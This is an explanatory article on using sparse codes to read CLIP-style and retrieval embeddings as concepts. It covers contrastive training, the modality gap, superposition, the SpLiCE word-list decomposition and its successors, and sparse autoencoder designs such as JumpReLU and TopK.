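# Sparse autoencoders and overcomplete dictionaries for reading dual-encoder embeddings as concepts

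## Dual-encoder embeddings and what a sparse code adds

A dual encoder is a model that turns two inputs into two vectors and scores their similarity with a single number. In CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, the inputs are an image and a text; in a search system, they are a query and a document. Each input's vector is called its embedding and consists of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Embeddings work well for finding the picture that fits a caption or the passage that answers a question, but they are hard to interpret because individual coordinates generally have no evident meaning.

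One response is to rewrite the embedding as a weighted sum of a few directions, called atoms, from a much larger set, called a dictionary. The dictionary is usually learned by training a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that breaks an embedding into atoms and rebuilds it from them. If each atom corresponded to a concept that a person could recognise and name, such as "dog" or "snow", the rewritten embedding would amount to a list of what the input contains. Whether atoms do correspond to concepts depends partly on how the dictionary is made and partly on the embeddings themselves.

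### Training on pairs of inputs

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs collected from the internet. CLIP has two networks, one for images and one for texts, trained together from scratch. Each network ends in a linear projection to a shared space with $d$ coordinates, and the model then scales every vector to length 1. The dot product of two such vectors is their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite.

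Training proceeds in batches of $N$ pairs. Let $x_i$ be the embedding of image $i$ and $y_i$ the embedding of its caption. The model computes all $N^2$ cosine similarities between the images and the captions in the batch, and the contrastive loss, known as InfoNCE, rewards it for ranking the true caption of each image above the others:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}\to\text{text}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(x_i\cdot y_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(x_i\cdot y_j/\tau)}$$

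The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the correct caption among the $N$ in the batch. CLIP averages this loss with the equivalent loss for matching each caption to its image. The learned temperature $\tau$ controls how much small differences in similarity affect the probabilities. It ended at 1/100 in CLIP, so if one caption's cosine similarity to an image is 0.05 higher than another's, its probability is $e^5$, or about 148, times as high. Radford and colleagues used a batch size of 32,768, so each image has one correct caption and 32,767 wrong ones.

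The loss depends on the embeddings only through their dot products, so applying the same rotation to all image and text embeddings leaves it unchanged. The objective therefore doesn't tie a concept to a particular coordinate. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) make the same point about word embeddings in *Toy Models of Superposition* and describe such a space as having no privileged basis. It makes sense to look for meaningful directions in this space, but there is no reason to expect them to line up with the axes.

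Later models kept this arrangement but changed the loss. *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) introduced SigLIP, a Google DeepMind model. Instead of making the pairs in a batch compete, SigLIP separately classifies each of the $N^2$ image-text combinations as matching or not. It multiplies the cosine similarity by a learned scale, adds a learned offset and applies a sigmoid to get the probability of a match. Zhai and colleagues found that this loss clearly outperformed the older one with batches below 16,000 pairs, but the gap closed as batches grew.

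Text-retrieval encoders work the same way, but with two texts. *RocketQA* (2020) describes a design in which one encoder embeds the passages of a collection ahead of time, another embeds the question when it arrives, and the system returns the passages whose vectors have the largest dot product with the question's vector. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (2020) made training efficient by reusing the passages of other questions in the batch as wrong answers, so that $B$ questions yield $B^2$ training pairs. *BiXSE* (2025) calls InfoNCE the de facto standard for training such models. *Yalda-Embedding* (2026), a Persian retrieval model, varies this setup by using one shared network for both sides, putting an instruction in front of the queries only, and applying the loss only in the direction from query to document. CLIP, SigLIP and the retrieval models all compute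 one vector for each input, independently of the other input, and compare only these two vectors, so anything in a picture that could matter for matching it to a text has to fit into a single vector.

The shared space also allows zero-shot classification, CLIP's best-known use, which labels an image with the class name whose text embedding is closest to the image embedding, without training on the task. Radford and colleagues put each class name into a sentence such as "A photo of a {label}.", embedded the sentences, and assigned each image to the nearest one. The best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. This matches the original ResNet-50 network, which was trained on 1.28 million labelled examples that CLIP did not use. The text encoder supplies one direction per class, and the classifier uses only the image embedding's dot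 products with those directions. Later work often tests a sparse code by replacing the original embedding with the rebuilt one and measuring how much zero-shot accuracy remains.

Despite the training on pairs, images and texts occupy separate regions of the shared space. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) named this separation the modality gap in *Mind the Gap*. Using 5,000 captioned photographs, they found that CLIP's image embeddings lie in one narrow cone on the unit sphere and its text embeddings in another. The average cosine similarity was 0.47 between two image embeddings and 0.51 between two text embeddings, whereas directions spread evenly over the sphere would average zero. The centres of the two groups were 0.82 apart, and the most distant points on the sphere are 2 apart. The cause is disputed. Liang and colleagues observed that networks with random weights already produce narrow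 cones, a different one for each initialisation, and argued that the contrastive loss then preserves the distance. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) removed those factors in a simulated ideal case, found that a gap still remained after training, and attributed it to the contrastive training itself. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists other groups' proposed causes, including mismatched pairs, too little training, and captions that carry less information than their images. The gap itself is well established. SigLIP also has one, according to *BiCLIP* (2026), and *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) still describes it as pronounced in many CLIP-type models.

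### Concepts as directions

Dictionary methods rest on the working hypothesis that an embedding is approximately a weighted sum of a few directions, where each direction stands for one concept and its weight represents how strongly that concept is present. This is the linear representation hypothesis. Elhage and colleagues split it into two claims, that a representation can be broken into pieces that make sense independently of one another and that each piece is a direction. The embedding of a dog in the snow would then be roughly a "dog" direction plus a "snow" direction, and the same "dog" direction would appear in the embedding of a dog on a sofa.

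The evidence that dual encoders are linear is favourable but partial. In *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024) placed one image in the top left quarter of a blank canvas and a second in the bottom right, embedded the composite with CLIP, and solved for the two weights that best rebuild its embedding from those of the original images. If CLIP were linear, the composite's embedding should be close to the average of the two. With ImageNet pictures the weights were 0.48 and 0.45, and the rebuilt vector had a cosine similarity of 0.76 with the real one. With captions joined end to end, the similarity was 0.88. Some of this similarity arises because CLIP's image and text embeddings each lie in a narrow cone. Three unrelated embeddings with pairwise cosines of 0.47, the average that Liang and colleagues measured for CLIP images,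 would give weights of 0.32 and a similarity of 0.55, so the results are weaker evidence of linearity than they would be if unrelated embeddings scored near zero.

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) ran a more demanding test in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, using image collections that contain every combination of known properties. One, dSprites, varies the shape, size, colour, orientation and position of simple figures. They averaged the embeddings of all images containing a square to get a vector for "square", did the same for every other value of every property, and then tried to rebuild each embedding as a sum of the vectors for its properties. Across CLIP, SigLIP and the image-only DINO models, these sums explained 40 to 60% of the variance, against 12 to 42% for a random baseline. Directions for different properties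 were close to perpendicular, with average cosines of about 0.1, compared with 0.32 in an untrained network. Models whose embeddings were closer to such sums also did better at recognising properties in combinations that their classifiers had not seen. However, the sums left roughly half of the variance unexplained, even after Uselis and colleagues had removed the part of each embedding unrelated to the properties in the collection, so a dictionary that reads embeddings as sums starts from an approximation.

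The same work proves that an embedding needs at least $k$ coordinates if linear classifiers are to read off $k$ properties correctly in every possible combination. Under that requirement, an embedding with 512 coordinates could hold at most 512 independent properties, whereas a person could easily list thousands of things that a photograph might show. But the requirement includes images in which hundreds of properties vary at once. Real photographs and sentences contain only a handful of things each, so the limit need not apply to them.

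That sparsity makes it workable to have more directions than coordinates. In a space with $d$ coordinates, at most $d$ directions can be exactly perpendicular, but if a small overlap is tolerable, the number grows exponentially with $d$. *Math for AI safety* (2026) states that the space has room for $e^{\Omega(\varepsilon^2 d)}$ directions whose pairwise cosines all stay within $\pm\varepsilon$. Two random directions in 512 dimensions typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{512}$, or 0.044. Storing more concepts than there are coordinates in this way is called superposition, and it causes interference. *Math for AI safety* illustrates this with five directions in the plane, arranged as a regular pentagon. When two neighbours, 72° apart, are both present with weight 1, the dot product with the first is 1.31 instead of the correct value of 1.

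Interference is smaller in 512 dimensions, provided that few concepts are present. Twenty random directions with weight 1 would disturb the reading of another by about 0.2 (0.044 times the square root of 20), while five hundred would disturb it by about 1, as much as the signal itself. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) gives bounds for this trade-off. Suppose that there are $m$ possible concepts and at most $k$ occur together. If any decoding procedure is allowed, on the order of $k\log(m/k)$ coordinates are enough to recover which concepts are present. If each concept has to be readable by a single dot product, the requirement grows roughly with $k^2$, so doubling the number of concepts per input roughly quadruples the coordinates needed. Adding an offset and a threshold to the dot product does not help much, which matters for sparse autoencoders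 because they compute their codes in essentially this way.

Elhage and colleagues found superposition in very small networks that had to represent five inputs in two dimensions. When all five inputs were usually active, the network kept the two most important ones, on perpendicular directions, and dropped the rest. When each input was zero 80% of the time, it stored four, in two opposite pairs, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. They cautioned that it is very unclear how far this applies to real networks. Unreadable coordinates also don't prove that there is superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) gives the counterexample of two concepts on perpendicular directions that are rotated 45° from the coordinate axes. Each coordinate responds to both concepts, but their directions are still perpendicular, so rotating back separates them without loss. If embeddings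 were like that, a new set of $d$ axes would be enough to read them; an overcomplete dictionary is the right tool only if there are more concepts than coordinates.

### The dictionary equation

All the methods in this field approximate an embedding $x$ by

$$x \approx Dz + b$$

Here $D$ is the dictionary, a matrix with $d$ rows and $m$ columns. Each column is one atom, usually scaled to length 1. The sparse code $z$ is a list of $m$ weights, one per atom. Nearly all of them are zero, and in most methods none are negative. The offset $b$ is the same for every input and captures what all embeddings share, which is a lot when they sit in a narrow cone. If there are two cones, one offset cannot be at the centre of both, which affects which atoms a dictionary contains. The dictionary is overcomplete when $m$ is larger than $d$. With 512 coordinates and 4,096 atoms, the expansion factor, $m$ divided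 by $d$, is 8. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) states the linear representation hypothesis as the claim that each representation has a sparse code over some overcomplete dictionary. Under that hypothesis, finding concepts means finding the right $D$.

Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, speak of lifting an embedding to its atoms, since the sparse code is longer than the embedding. The code gives one possible way to divide the embedding into parts. It contains no new information about the image or text, because it is computed from the embedding alone, and the vector rebuilt from it usually loses a little of the original. When the dictionary is overcomplete, meaning it has more atoms than the embedding has coordinates, infinitely many lists of weights give exactly the same vector. The method chooses among them by sparsity,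 measured as either the number of nonzero weights or the sum of their absolute values.

An example in two dimensions shows what this choice can and cannot do. Leave out the offset, so that the letter b is free to name an atom, and take three atoms of length 1:

- a = (1, 0)
- b = (0, 1)
- c = (0.6, 0.8)

The embedding to explain is the point (0.6, 0.8). It can be written as 0.6a + 0.8b, as 1c, or as a blend of the two, such as 0.3a + 0.4b + 0.5c. The first description uses two atoms with a total weight of 1.4, the second uses one atom with a total weight of 1, and the blend uses three atoms with a total weight of 1.2. The description using only c is the sparsest by both number of atoms and total weight.

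Suppose a stands for "dog", b for "snow" and c for "sled". This point could come from a photograph of a dog in the snow with no sled, or from a photograph of a sled alone. The sparse code would contain "sled" at full strength in both cases, which is correct only for the second photograph. The coordinates are identical, so the point alone cannot show which photograph produced it. Dot products don't distinguish the two cases either, because they are 0.6 for a, 0.8 for b and 1 for c, which makes all three concepts look present. Elhage and colleagues point to the same difficulty when more concepts occur together than the arrangement of directions can support, because several different reconstructions then fit one vector.

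A large collection of embeddings constrains the choice of atoms more than a single embedding does. If dogs and snow appear separately and in varying strengths, the points spread over the whole area between a and b, and a dictionary needs both atoms to cover them. If they always appear together in the same proportion, the points fall on the line through c, and the data support a single atom for "dog in the snow", even if a person would see two concepts. In practice the method has to learn the atoms as well as the weights, which makes the problem harder. Dhimoïla and colleagues describe recovering concepts from embeddings as ill-posed in general, because many dictionaries can account for the same data, and proofs of a unique solution require extra conditions. So whatever method builds the dictionary, rebuilding an embedding accurately from a few atoms does not show that the encoder composed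 it from those atoms, or that they deserve the names people give them.

### From image patches to embeddings

Olshausen and Field proposed sparse coding in 1996 as an account of how the visual system might represent natural images, with each image patch as a sum of a few elements from an overcomplete set. Signal processing researchers adopted the idea, and K-SVD, an algorithm that Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein published in 2006, became a standard way to learn a dictionary by alternating between finding the codes and updating the atoms. Sparse coding was later applied to language. Faruqui and colleagues, in *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (2015), converted dense word vectors into longer sparse ones by penalizing the total weight, and Arora and colleagues (2018) used sparse coding to split the vector of an ambiguous word into directions for its separate senses. In 2023 two groups,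 led by Bricken at Anthropic and by Cunningham, trained sparse autoencoders on the inner layers of language models and reported atoms that people could interpret, which prompted most of the current work. Within a year or two, researchers extended this work to the final embeddings of dual encoders. Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, trained sparse autoencoders on CLIP, SigLIP and its successor SigLIP2, along with one model of a different type. Bhalla and colleagues had already taken a more direct approach with CLIP, using the text embeddings of common words as the dictionary so that the atoms had names from the start.

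## Decomposing an image embedding into a fixed list of words

SpLiCE, a method by Bhalla and colleagues, uses a fixed dictionary and chooses a few words from it for each image. This is a case of sparse recovery, the problem of finding the few atoms of a given dictionary that add up to a given vector.

### The word list

Bhalla and colleagues collected the most frequent words and two-word phrases from the captions of LAION-400M, the web collection on which most CLIP variants train. They filtered out sexual and otherwise unsafe material and pruned near-duplicates so that no two entries' text embeddings have a cosine similarity above 0.9. They also dropped any phrase whose embedding was that close to the average of its two words' embeddings, since the words alone could express it. The list has 10,000 single words, such as "coffee", and 5,000 phrases, such as "birthday party". With 512 coordinates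 per embedding, the expansion factor is about 29. Earlier methods asked a language model for words relevant to a particular set of classes, whereas a list drawn from web captions suits any task but inherits their biases.

The modality gap prevents these atoms from being used directly. A sum of word embeddings with non-negative weights stays within the cone they span, but image embeddings lie in a different cone. In the OpenCLIP model that Bhalla and colleagues used, two images or two captions had an average cosine of about 0.3, while an image and a caption averaged about zero. They therefore subtracted the average image embedding, estimated on the captioned photographs of MSCOCO, from every image embedding, and the average word embedding from every word embedding. They then rescaled the results to length 1, after which all three average cosines were zero. To check what the subtraction removes,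 they decomposed the average image embedding and got words such as "closeup", "flickr" and "posed", which describe photographs in general.

### Choosing words for one image

Ideally, the code would use the fewest words that bring the rebuilt embedding within a chosen cosine of the original. There are about $10^{65}$ ways to pick 20 words from 15,000, so nobody can search them all. SpLiCE instead solves an easier problem, the non-negative lasso, which penalizes the total weight rather than the number of words:

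$$\min_{z\ge 0}\ \|Dz-\tilde{x}\|^2+2\lambda\|z\|_1$$

Here $\tilde{x}$ is the centred image embedding, $D$ holds the centred word embeddings, $z$ is the sparse code and $\|z\|_1$ is the sum of its weights. (Bhalla and colleagues write $z$, $C$ and $w$ for our $\tilde{x}$, $D$ and $z$.) $\lambda$ controls how strongly that sum is penalized. To return to CLIP's space, SpLiCE adds the average image embedding back to $Dz$ and rescales the sum to length 1.

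A dictionary with a single atom $v$ shows what the penalty does. Both $v$ and $\tilde{x}$ have length 1, so the quantity to minimize is

$$z^2-2z\,(v\cdot\tilde{x})+1+2\lambda z$$

Its slope is zero at $z=v\cdot\tilde{x}-\lambda$. If that value is negative, the best permitted weight is zero, which gives

$$z=\max(0,\ v\cdot\tilde{x}-\lambda)$$

Bhalla and colleagues report that penalties of around 0.2 to 0.3 left 5 to 20 words per image on most datasets. With $\lambda=0.25$, an atom whose cosine with the image is 0.2 gets no weight, and an atom at 0.6 gets 0.35. The penalty also shrinks the weights of the words it keeps, small weights proportionally more than large ones. Two perpendicular atoms with true weights of 0.8 and 0.6 would get 0.55 and 0.35, so their ratio would rise from 1.33 to 1.57. Rescaling the rebuilt vector restores its length but doesn't correct the ratio, which is a reason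 not to read the weights as exact amounts.

With many atoms, the same rule applies to each one, except that the dot product is with the part of the embedding that the other atoms leave unexplained. The code therefore differs from a list of the nearest words. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the embedding coincided with the "sled" atom and had dot products of 0.6 with "dog" and 0.8 with "snow". The lasso with $\lambda=0.25$ gives "sled" a weight of 0.75. What remains has dot products of 0.15 with "dog" and 0.2 with "snow", both below the threshold, so neither enters the code. One synonym can keep another out in the same way, so a word's absence from the code doesn't mean that the image lacks the thing it names.

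Bhalla and colleagues exclude negative weights because they often have no readable meaning. Some words, such as "day", have an opposite, but it is hard to say what a negative weight on "tiger" would mean. CLIP also doesn't place antonyms in opposite directions, which would give a cosine of −1. The average cosine for 71 antonym pairs was 0.72 before centring and 0.14 after it. Even after centring, the average cosine between a word and its negation with "not" was 0.61. If the list includes both words in an antonym pair, either meaning can be represented with a positive weight.

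### Conditions for a sparse decomposition

Bhalla and colleagues set out four conditions that together guarantee such a decomposition:

- Each image or text contains only a few of all possible concepts.
- The encoders capture these concepts and ignore everything else, such as lighting, camera orientation or the choice between synonyms.
- An embedding is a linear function of the concepts.
- An image and a text with the same concepts have the same embedding.

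Linearity makes an image embedding a sum of one direction per concept. Alignment lets a text direction replace each image direction, and the first condition keeps the sum short. The proof also assumes that the embedding of a single word is the text direction of its concept. The conditions guarantee that a short list of words exists, but not that the list is unique or that the lasso finds it. Bhalla and colleagues do not claim that the conditions hold exactly.

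The sparsity of images is plausible, and Bhalla and colleagues support it indirectly with psychological studies in which people described an object with up to 20 properties. Their evidence for linearity comes from the test with composite images. Besides the ImageNet result, they report weights of 0.45 and 0.42 on CIFAR-100 (small pictures in 100 classes), with a cosine of 0.75. With captions, the weights were 0.59 for the first caption and 0.47 for the second, so the order of the text seems to matter, which it would not in a plain sum of concepts.

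SpLiCE's own output violates the condition that CLIP embeddings encode only concepts. One photograph's code included "macro shot" and another's "blackandwhite bw", so the embeddings also carry information about camera and colour.

Alignment also fails, and centring corrects it only on average. Bhalla and colleagues note that, with or without centring, photographs are less similar to their true captions than a word is to its "not" version, which puts the centred average below 0.61. Under perfect alignment, a caption that covered everything in its photograph would score 1. Captions omit a lot, which explains some of the shortfall, but there is also evidence that image and text embeddings differ in geometry. *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings* (Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues, 2026) introduced GRACE, which applies a learned rotation to all word embeddings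 before adding them up. In a test of matching a sentence to one of five clips from different videos, the rotation raised accuracy from 75.9% to 81.4%. The rotation preserves every angle between words, so the gain must come from a better fit between the words as a group and the visual embeddings. But GRACE's formula doesn't subtract averages, so the rotation may be doing part of what centring does in SpLiCE.

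### Good labels from a poor reconstruction

Bhalla and colleagues repeated zero-shot classification with the rebuilt embeddings. With 20 to 35 words per image, accuracy fell by 0 to 9 percentage points on four standard datasets. Later groups that used SpLiCE as a baseline measured larger drops in accuracy. Peirone and colleagues ran it on ImageNet. In *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026), Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues ran the official code with default settings on five datasets, including CUB, which covers 200 bird species.

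| Images | Tested by | CLIP | SpLiCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUN397, scenes | Bhalla and colleagues | 67% | 66% |
| Caltech101, objects | Bhalla and colleagues | 90% | 86% |
| VOC 2007, objects | Bhalla and colleagues | 92% | 83% |
| ImageNet | Peirone and colleagues | 62% | 43% |
| ImageNet | Ozdemir and colleagues | 53% | 30% |
| CIFAR-100 | Ozdemir and colleagues | 41% | 27% |
| CUB, birds | Ozdemir and colleagues | 47% | 7% |

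The rows are not strictly comparable because the three groups used different CLIP models, a higher penalty leaves fewer words, and Ozdemir and colleagues report the harmonic mean of accuracy on two sets of classes. Even so, a few words preserve most of CLIP's accuracy for broad categories but not for fine ones.

Bhalla and colleagues had noticed the problem on ImageNet, where many classes are animals that are hard to describe in one or two words, such as the red-breasted merganser. Sometimes a combination of words describes the class well, as when the code for curly-coated retrievers combines "poodle", "retriever dog" and "black dog". Telling 200 kinds of bird apart this way is much harder. Adding the ImageNet class names to the list raised accuracy significantly, but a code that consists of the class name explains little about why CLIP chose that class.

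Bhalla and colleagues compared the word list with 15,000 random directions and with dictionaries of the same size learned from embeddings. The words performed clearly better than both on zero-shot classification. More surprisingly, they often reconstructed the original embeddings no better than the random directions did, as measured by cosine similarity.

Random directions are a stronger baseline than one might expect. In 512 dimensions, the best of 15,000 random directions has a cosine of about 0.17 with a given vector and so accounts for about 3% of its squared length. Choosing twenty directions this way, one after another, accounts for about 45%, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.67. The classification test also misses many errors. It uses only the dot products with the class names, and the 100 class names of CIFAR-100 span at most 100 of the 512 dimensions. An error in the remaining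 dimensions lowers the cosine without changing which class scores highest. Word atoms come from the same text encoder as the class names, so they are likely to get those dot products right even when they miss much of the rest of the embedding. ImageNet's 1,000 class names can span all 512 dimensions, so fewer errors leave the top class unchanged.

Bhalla and colleagues attribute the low cosine to non-semantic content, or "noise", which CLIP encodes and a list of words cannot express. Alternatively, the list may miss real structure, such as species, relations between objects, or any meaning that takes a longer phrase. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025), which derives its concepts from the embeddings and uses SpLiCE as a baseline, includes descriptions such as "Close-up of butterfly feeding on a flower". SpLiCE could list "butterfly" and "flower" but could not record that the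 butterfly is feeding on the flower.

The lost accuracy suggests that noise is not the whole explanation, because discarding pure noise should not make classification worse. With 512 words per image, SpLiCE recovered CLIP's ImageNet accuracy of 55.2%, so the shorter codes had dropped something useful. Adding more common words to the list did not raise the low cosine, however. Bhalla and colleagues found that lists of 5,000 and 10,000 words gave the same cosine on CIFAR-100, and the longer list improved only zero-shot accuracy. The two explanations also overlap. For example, "macro shot" describes the camera rather than the subject, but it counts as readable content because the phrase is in the list.

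Bhalla and colleagues also tested SpLiCE's design choices by changing them one at a time. On CIFAR-100 they measured zero-shot accuracy and the cosine similarity between each embedding and its reconstruction, and on MSCOCO they measured how far the chosen words were from the words of human captions. All three measures got worse without centring. Replacing the word list with one written by a language model lowered accuracy and cosine similarity. Allowing negative weights slightly improved cosine similarity but moved the chosen words further from the captions, because many of the words with negative weights named things that were not in the picture.

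### Auditing a dataset

Some uses need only the words, such as finding what CLIP associates with a class of images. Bhalla and colleagues did this by averaging the codes of all images in a class. In CIFAR-100, "bra" and "swimwear" were among the ten strongest words for the class "woman". For "man", the only items of clothing among the top 50 were "uniform", "tuxedo" and "apparel". They then looked through the pictures and found that at least 70 of the 600 images of women showed them in bikinis or underwear, or partly undressed. The same procedure linked monarch butterflies in ImageNet to "lilac flowers", and nearly half of the monarch pictures in the validation set did contain purple flowers.

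The audit works without labels or training, and averaging over hundreds of images should make it less sensitive to errors in single codes. Someone still has to look at the pictures. For the ImageNet class "kimono", "doll" was the seventh most common word, although every picture showed a real person. The word comes from an association in CLIP or its training captions, or possibly from the decomposition itself, and the code alone is not enough to tell which. Because the weights are named, a user can also edit them, for example by removing "glasses" from the code for a portrait. In a small user study, people preferred SpLiCE's explanations to those of two earlier methods.

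### Longer lists and adjusted words

Later work kept the named atoms but changed either the list or how weights are assigned. Yamaguchi, Nishida and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-shot Concept Bottleneck Models*, extracted about 5 million noun phrases from caption collections. For each image, their method, Z-CBM, retrieves the 2,048 phrases with the nearest embeddings and runs a lasso over only those, which keeps the total time to about 55 milliseconds per image. ImageNet accuracy rose with the size of the list, from 59.2% with 4,000 phrases written by a language model to 61.5% with 45,000 phrases from captions and 62.7% with all 5 million. CLIP itself scored 61.9%. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that the rebuilt embedding can classify images better than the original because it is a sum of text embeddings and so lies closer to the embeddings of the class names. The advantage disappeared with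 the two strongest encoders they tried.

These figures support the view that SpLiCE's list was too small, but the codes are also much longer. Yamaguchi and colleagues set the penalty so that more than 10% of the candidates kept a nonzero weight, which means over 200 phrases per image. Z-CBM also allows negative weights. For a picture of a West Highland white terrier, the weight largest in absolute value was a negative one, for "maltese dog terrier". When Ozdemir and colleagues ran Z-CBM on a different CLIP model, it scored 46% on ImageNet, compared with 53% for CLIP, and 19% on birds, compared with 47%, although Yamaguchi and colleagues had found almost no loss on birds.

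Ozdemir and colleagues' own method, EZPC, adjusts the atoms during training. They start as the text embeddings of several thousand phrases, and training changes them to preserve CLIP's predictions, with a penalty for moving away from their starting points. An atom's original phrase may therefore no longer describe it. An image's score on each phrase is a dot product, so there is no lasso to solve and the scores are not sparse. Accuracy reached 48% on ImageNet and 46.5% on birds, the latter less than a point below CLIP's. When the researchers gave more priority to preserving the predictions, accuracy rose slightly, but phrases unrelated to the image began to appear in the explanations.

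GRACE keeps the words fixed relative to one another and trains a network to assign the weights. Peirone and colleagues train it to make each rebuilt embedding closer to its own original than to those of other images, and to preserve the similarities between images. They don't require an exact match, which they consider impossible across the modality gap. On ImageNet, GRACE reached 48% against SpLiCE's 43%, and its agreement with CLIP's predictions was 60% against 51%. On pairs of videos, differences between GRACE's weights matched human similarity ratings better than SpLiCE's did, with an average rank correlation of 0.56 against 0.51. However, GRACE's codes are less concise. With a list of 2,139 words, the 50 largest weights made up only 73% of the total.

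*Concepts from Representations* (2026) selects the phrases for its list by how well they reconstruct the embeddings, and reports average zero-shot accuracy comparable to CLIP's. Other papers keep SpLiCE's fixed list but apply it to new kinds of embeddings. *What Does Prompt Learning Change?* (2026) decomposes text embeddings before and after training has altered the prompt, and *What's in an Earth Embedding?* (2026) applies the method to encoders of geographic locations. *SCoCCA* (2026) still uses the lasso for new images, but replaces the fixed list with atoms learned from paired image and text embeddings.

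## Learning the atoms with a sparse autoencoder

A fixed word list gives every atom a name but may lack directions that the embeddings contain. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its atoms from the embeddings themselves, and researchers look for names afterwards. *Discover-then-Name* (Rao, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) trained an SAE on CLIP embeddings of images from CC3M, a web collection of about three million captioned pictures. Training needs no labels or captions, because each embedding is both the input and the target.

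### One training step

An SAE has an encoder, which computes the sparse code, and a decoder, which rebuilds the embedding from the code. The decoder is the dictionary equation $x \approx Dz + b$. Unlike SpLiCE, an SAE learns $D$ during training and uses a single matrix multiplication in place of the lasso.

The encoder subtracts the offset $b$ from the embedding, multiplies the result by a matrix $W$ with one row per atom, and adds a second offset $e$ with one entry per atom:

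$$u = W(x-b)+e$$

Each entry $u_i$ is a score for atom $i$, which is high when the centred embedding points in the direction of row $i$. A sparsifying function $\sigma$ sets most of the scores to zero, and the decoder adds up the atoms that remain:

$$z=\sigma(u),\qquad \hat{x}=Dz+b$$

Training adjusts $D$, $W$, $b$ and $e$ to lower the squared error $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2$, while CLIP stays fixed. Let $r=x-\hat{x}$ be the part of the embedding that the reconstruction missed. Gradient descent moves atom $d_i$ in proportion to $z_i r$, so every active atom turns towards the missing part, and atoms with larger weights turn further. It also changes row $i$ of $W$ in proportion to $(d_i\cdot r)(x-b)$. This raises the atom's score for similar embeddings if a larger weight would have reduced the error, and lowers it otherwise. An atom with a weight of zero does not change. These updates repeat over many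 batches of embeddings.

Groups differ in how they handle the offsets and starting values. Papadimitriou and colleagues do not subtract $b$ before encoding. This doesn't change what the encoder can compute, because $W(x-b)+e$ equals $Wx$ plus a constant that $e$ can absorb, but it can affect where training starts. *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025), a study of language models, initializes $b$ to the geometric median of the data, the point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors. It also initializes $D$ to the transpose of $W$, so each atom starts out pointing in the direction that its encoder row detects. Rao and colleagues' formula has no offsets, so the atoms must supply whatever all image embeddings share.

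### Sparsifying functions

Early SAEs for language models used ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero, together with a penalty on the total weight:

$$z_i=\max(0,u_i),\qquad \mathcal{L}=\|x-\hat{x}\|^2+\lambda\sum_i z_i$$

Rao and colleagues trained their SAE this way. Penalizing the number of active atoms would be more direct, but that number changes in jumps, so gradient descent has no slope to follow. The sum of the weights, called the L1 penalty, does have a slope, but it depends on the size of the weights as well as their number, so it shrinks them just as the lasso does in SpLiCE. Halving every weight and doubling the length of every atom would also halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction, so training usually holds the atoms at length 1.

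ReLU causes a further distortion, which *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) traces to its single threshold. The threshold determines whether an atom is active and is also the zero point for its weight. Suppose an atom's score is 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6 when its concept is present, and anything up to 0.2 when it is absent. To keep the atom inactive when the concept is absent, training has to lower its offset by 0.2, which reduces the three correct weights to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Multiplying these by 5/3 restores the middle weight to 0.5, but the other two become 0.33 and 0.67.

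JumpReLU separates the two roles. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, gave each atom its own threshold $\theta_i$ and left scores above it unchanged:

$$z_i=\begin{cases}u_i & \text{if } u_i>\theta_i\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad \mathcal{L}=\|x-\hat{x}\|^2+\lambda\|z\|_0$$

Here $\|z\|_0$ is the number of nonzero weights. The penalty no longer depends on the size of the weights, so it does not shrink them. With a threshold of 0.2, for example, the scores 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 pass through unchanged.

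The thresholds are hard to train because a tiny change in $\theta_i$ usually has no effect on the loss for a single embedding. It does affect the average loss over many embeddings, because raising $\theta_i$ slightly turns the atom off for the few whose score was just above it. For each of these, turning the atom off lowers the penalty by $\lambda$ but usually increases the reconstruction error. Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate this trade-off from the embeddings whose scores fall in a narrow window around the threshold, and training moves $\theta_i$ towards the point where the two effects balance. Because $\lambda$ controls the number of active atoms only indirectly, reaching a target such as 20 takes several training runs.

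TopK sets the number directly. It keeps the $k$ highest scores for each embedding and sets the rest to zero:

$$z_i=\begin{cases}u_i & \text{if } u_i \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest entries of } u\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

TopK needs no sparsity penalty and therefore avoids shrinkage, but it uses $k$ atoms whether the image shows a blank wall or a crowded street. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) relaxes this constraint by keeping the $n\times k$ highest scores in a batch of $n$ inputs. Suppose a batch has two embeddings with scores (0.9, 0.1, 0) and (0.7, 0.6, 0.5), and $k$ is 2. TopK keeps 0.9 and 0.1 for the first and 0.7 and 0.6 for the second. BatchTopK keeps the four highest scores across the batch, which gives the first embedding one atom and the second three.

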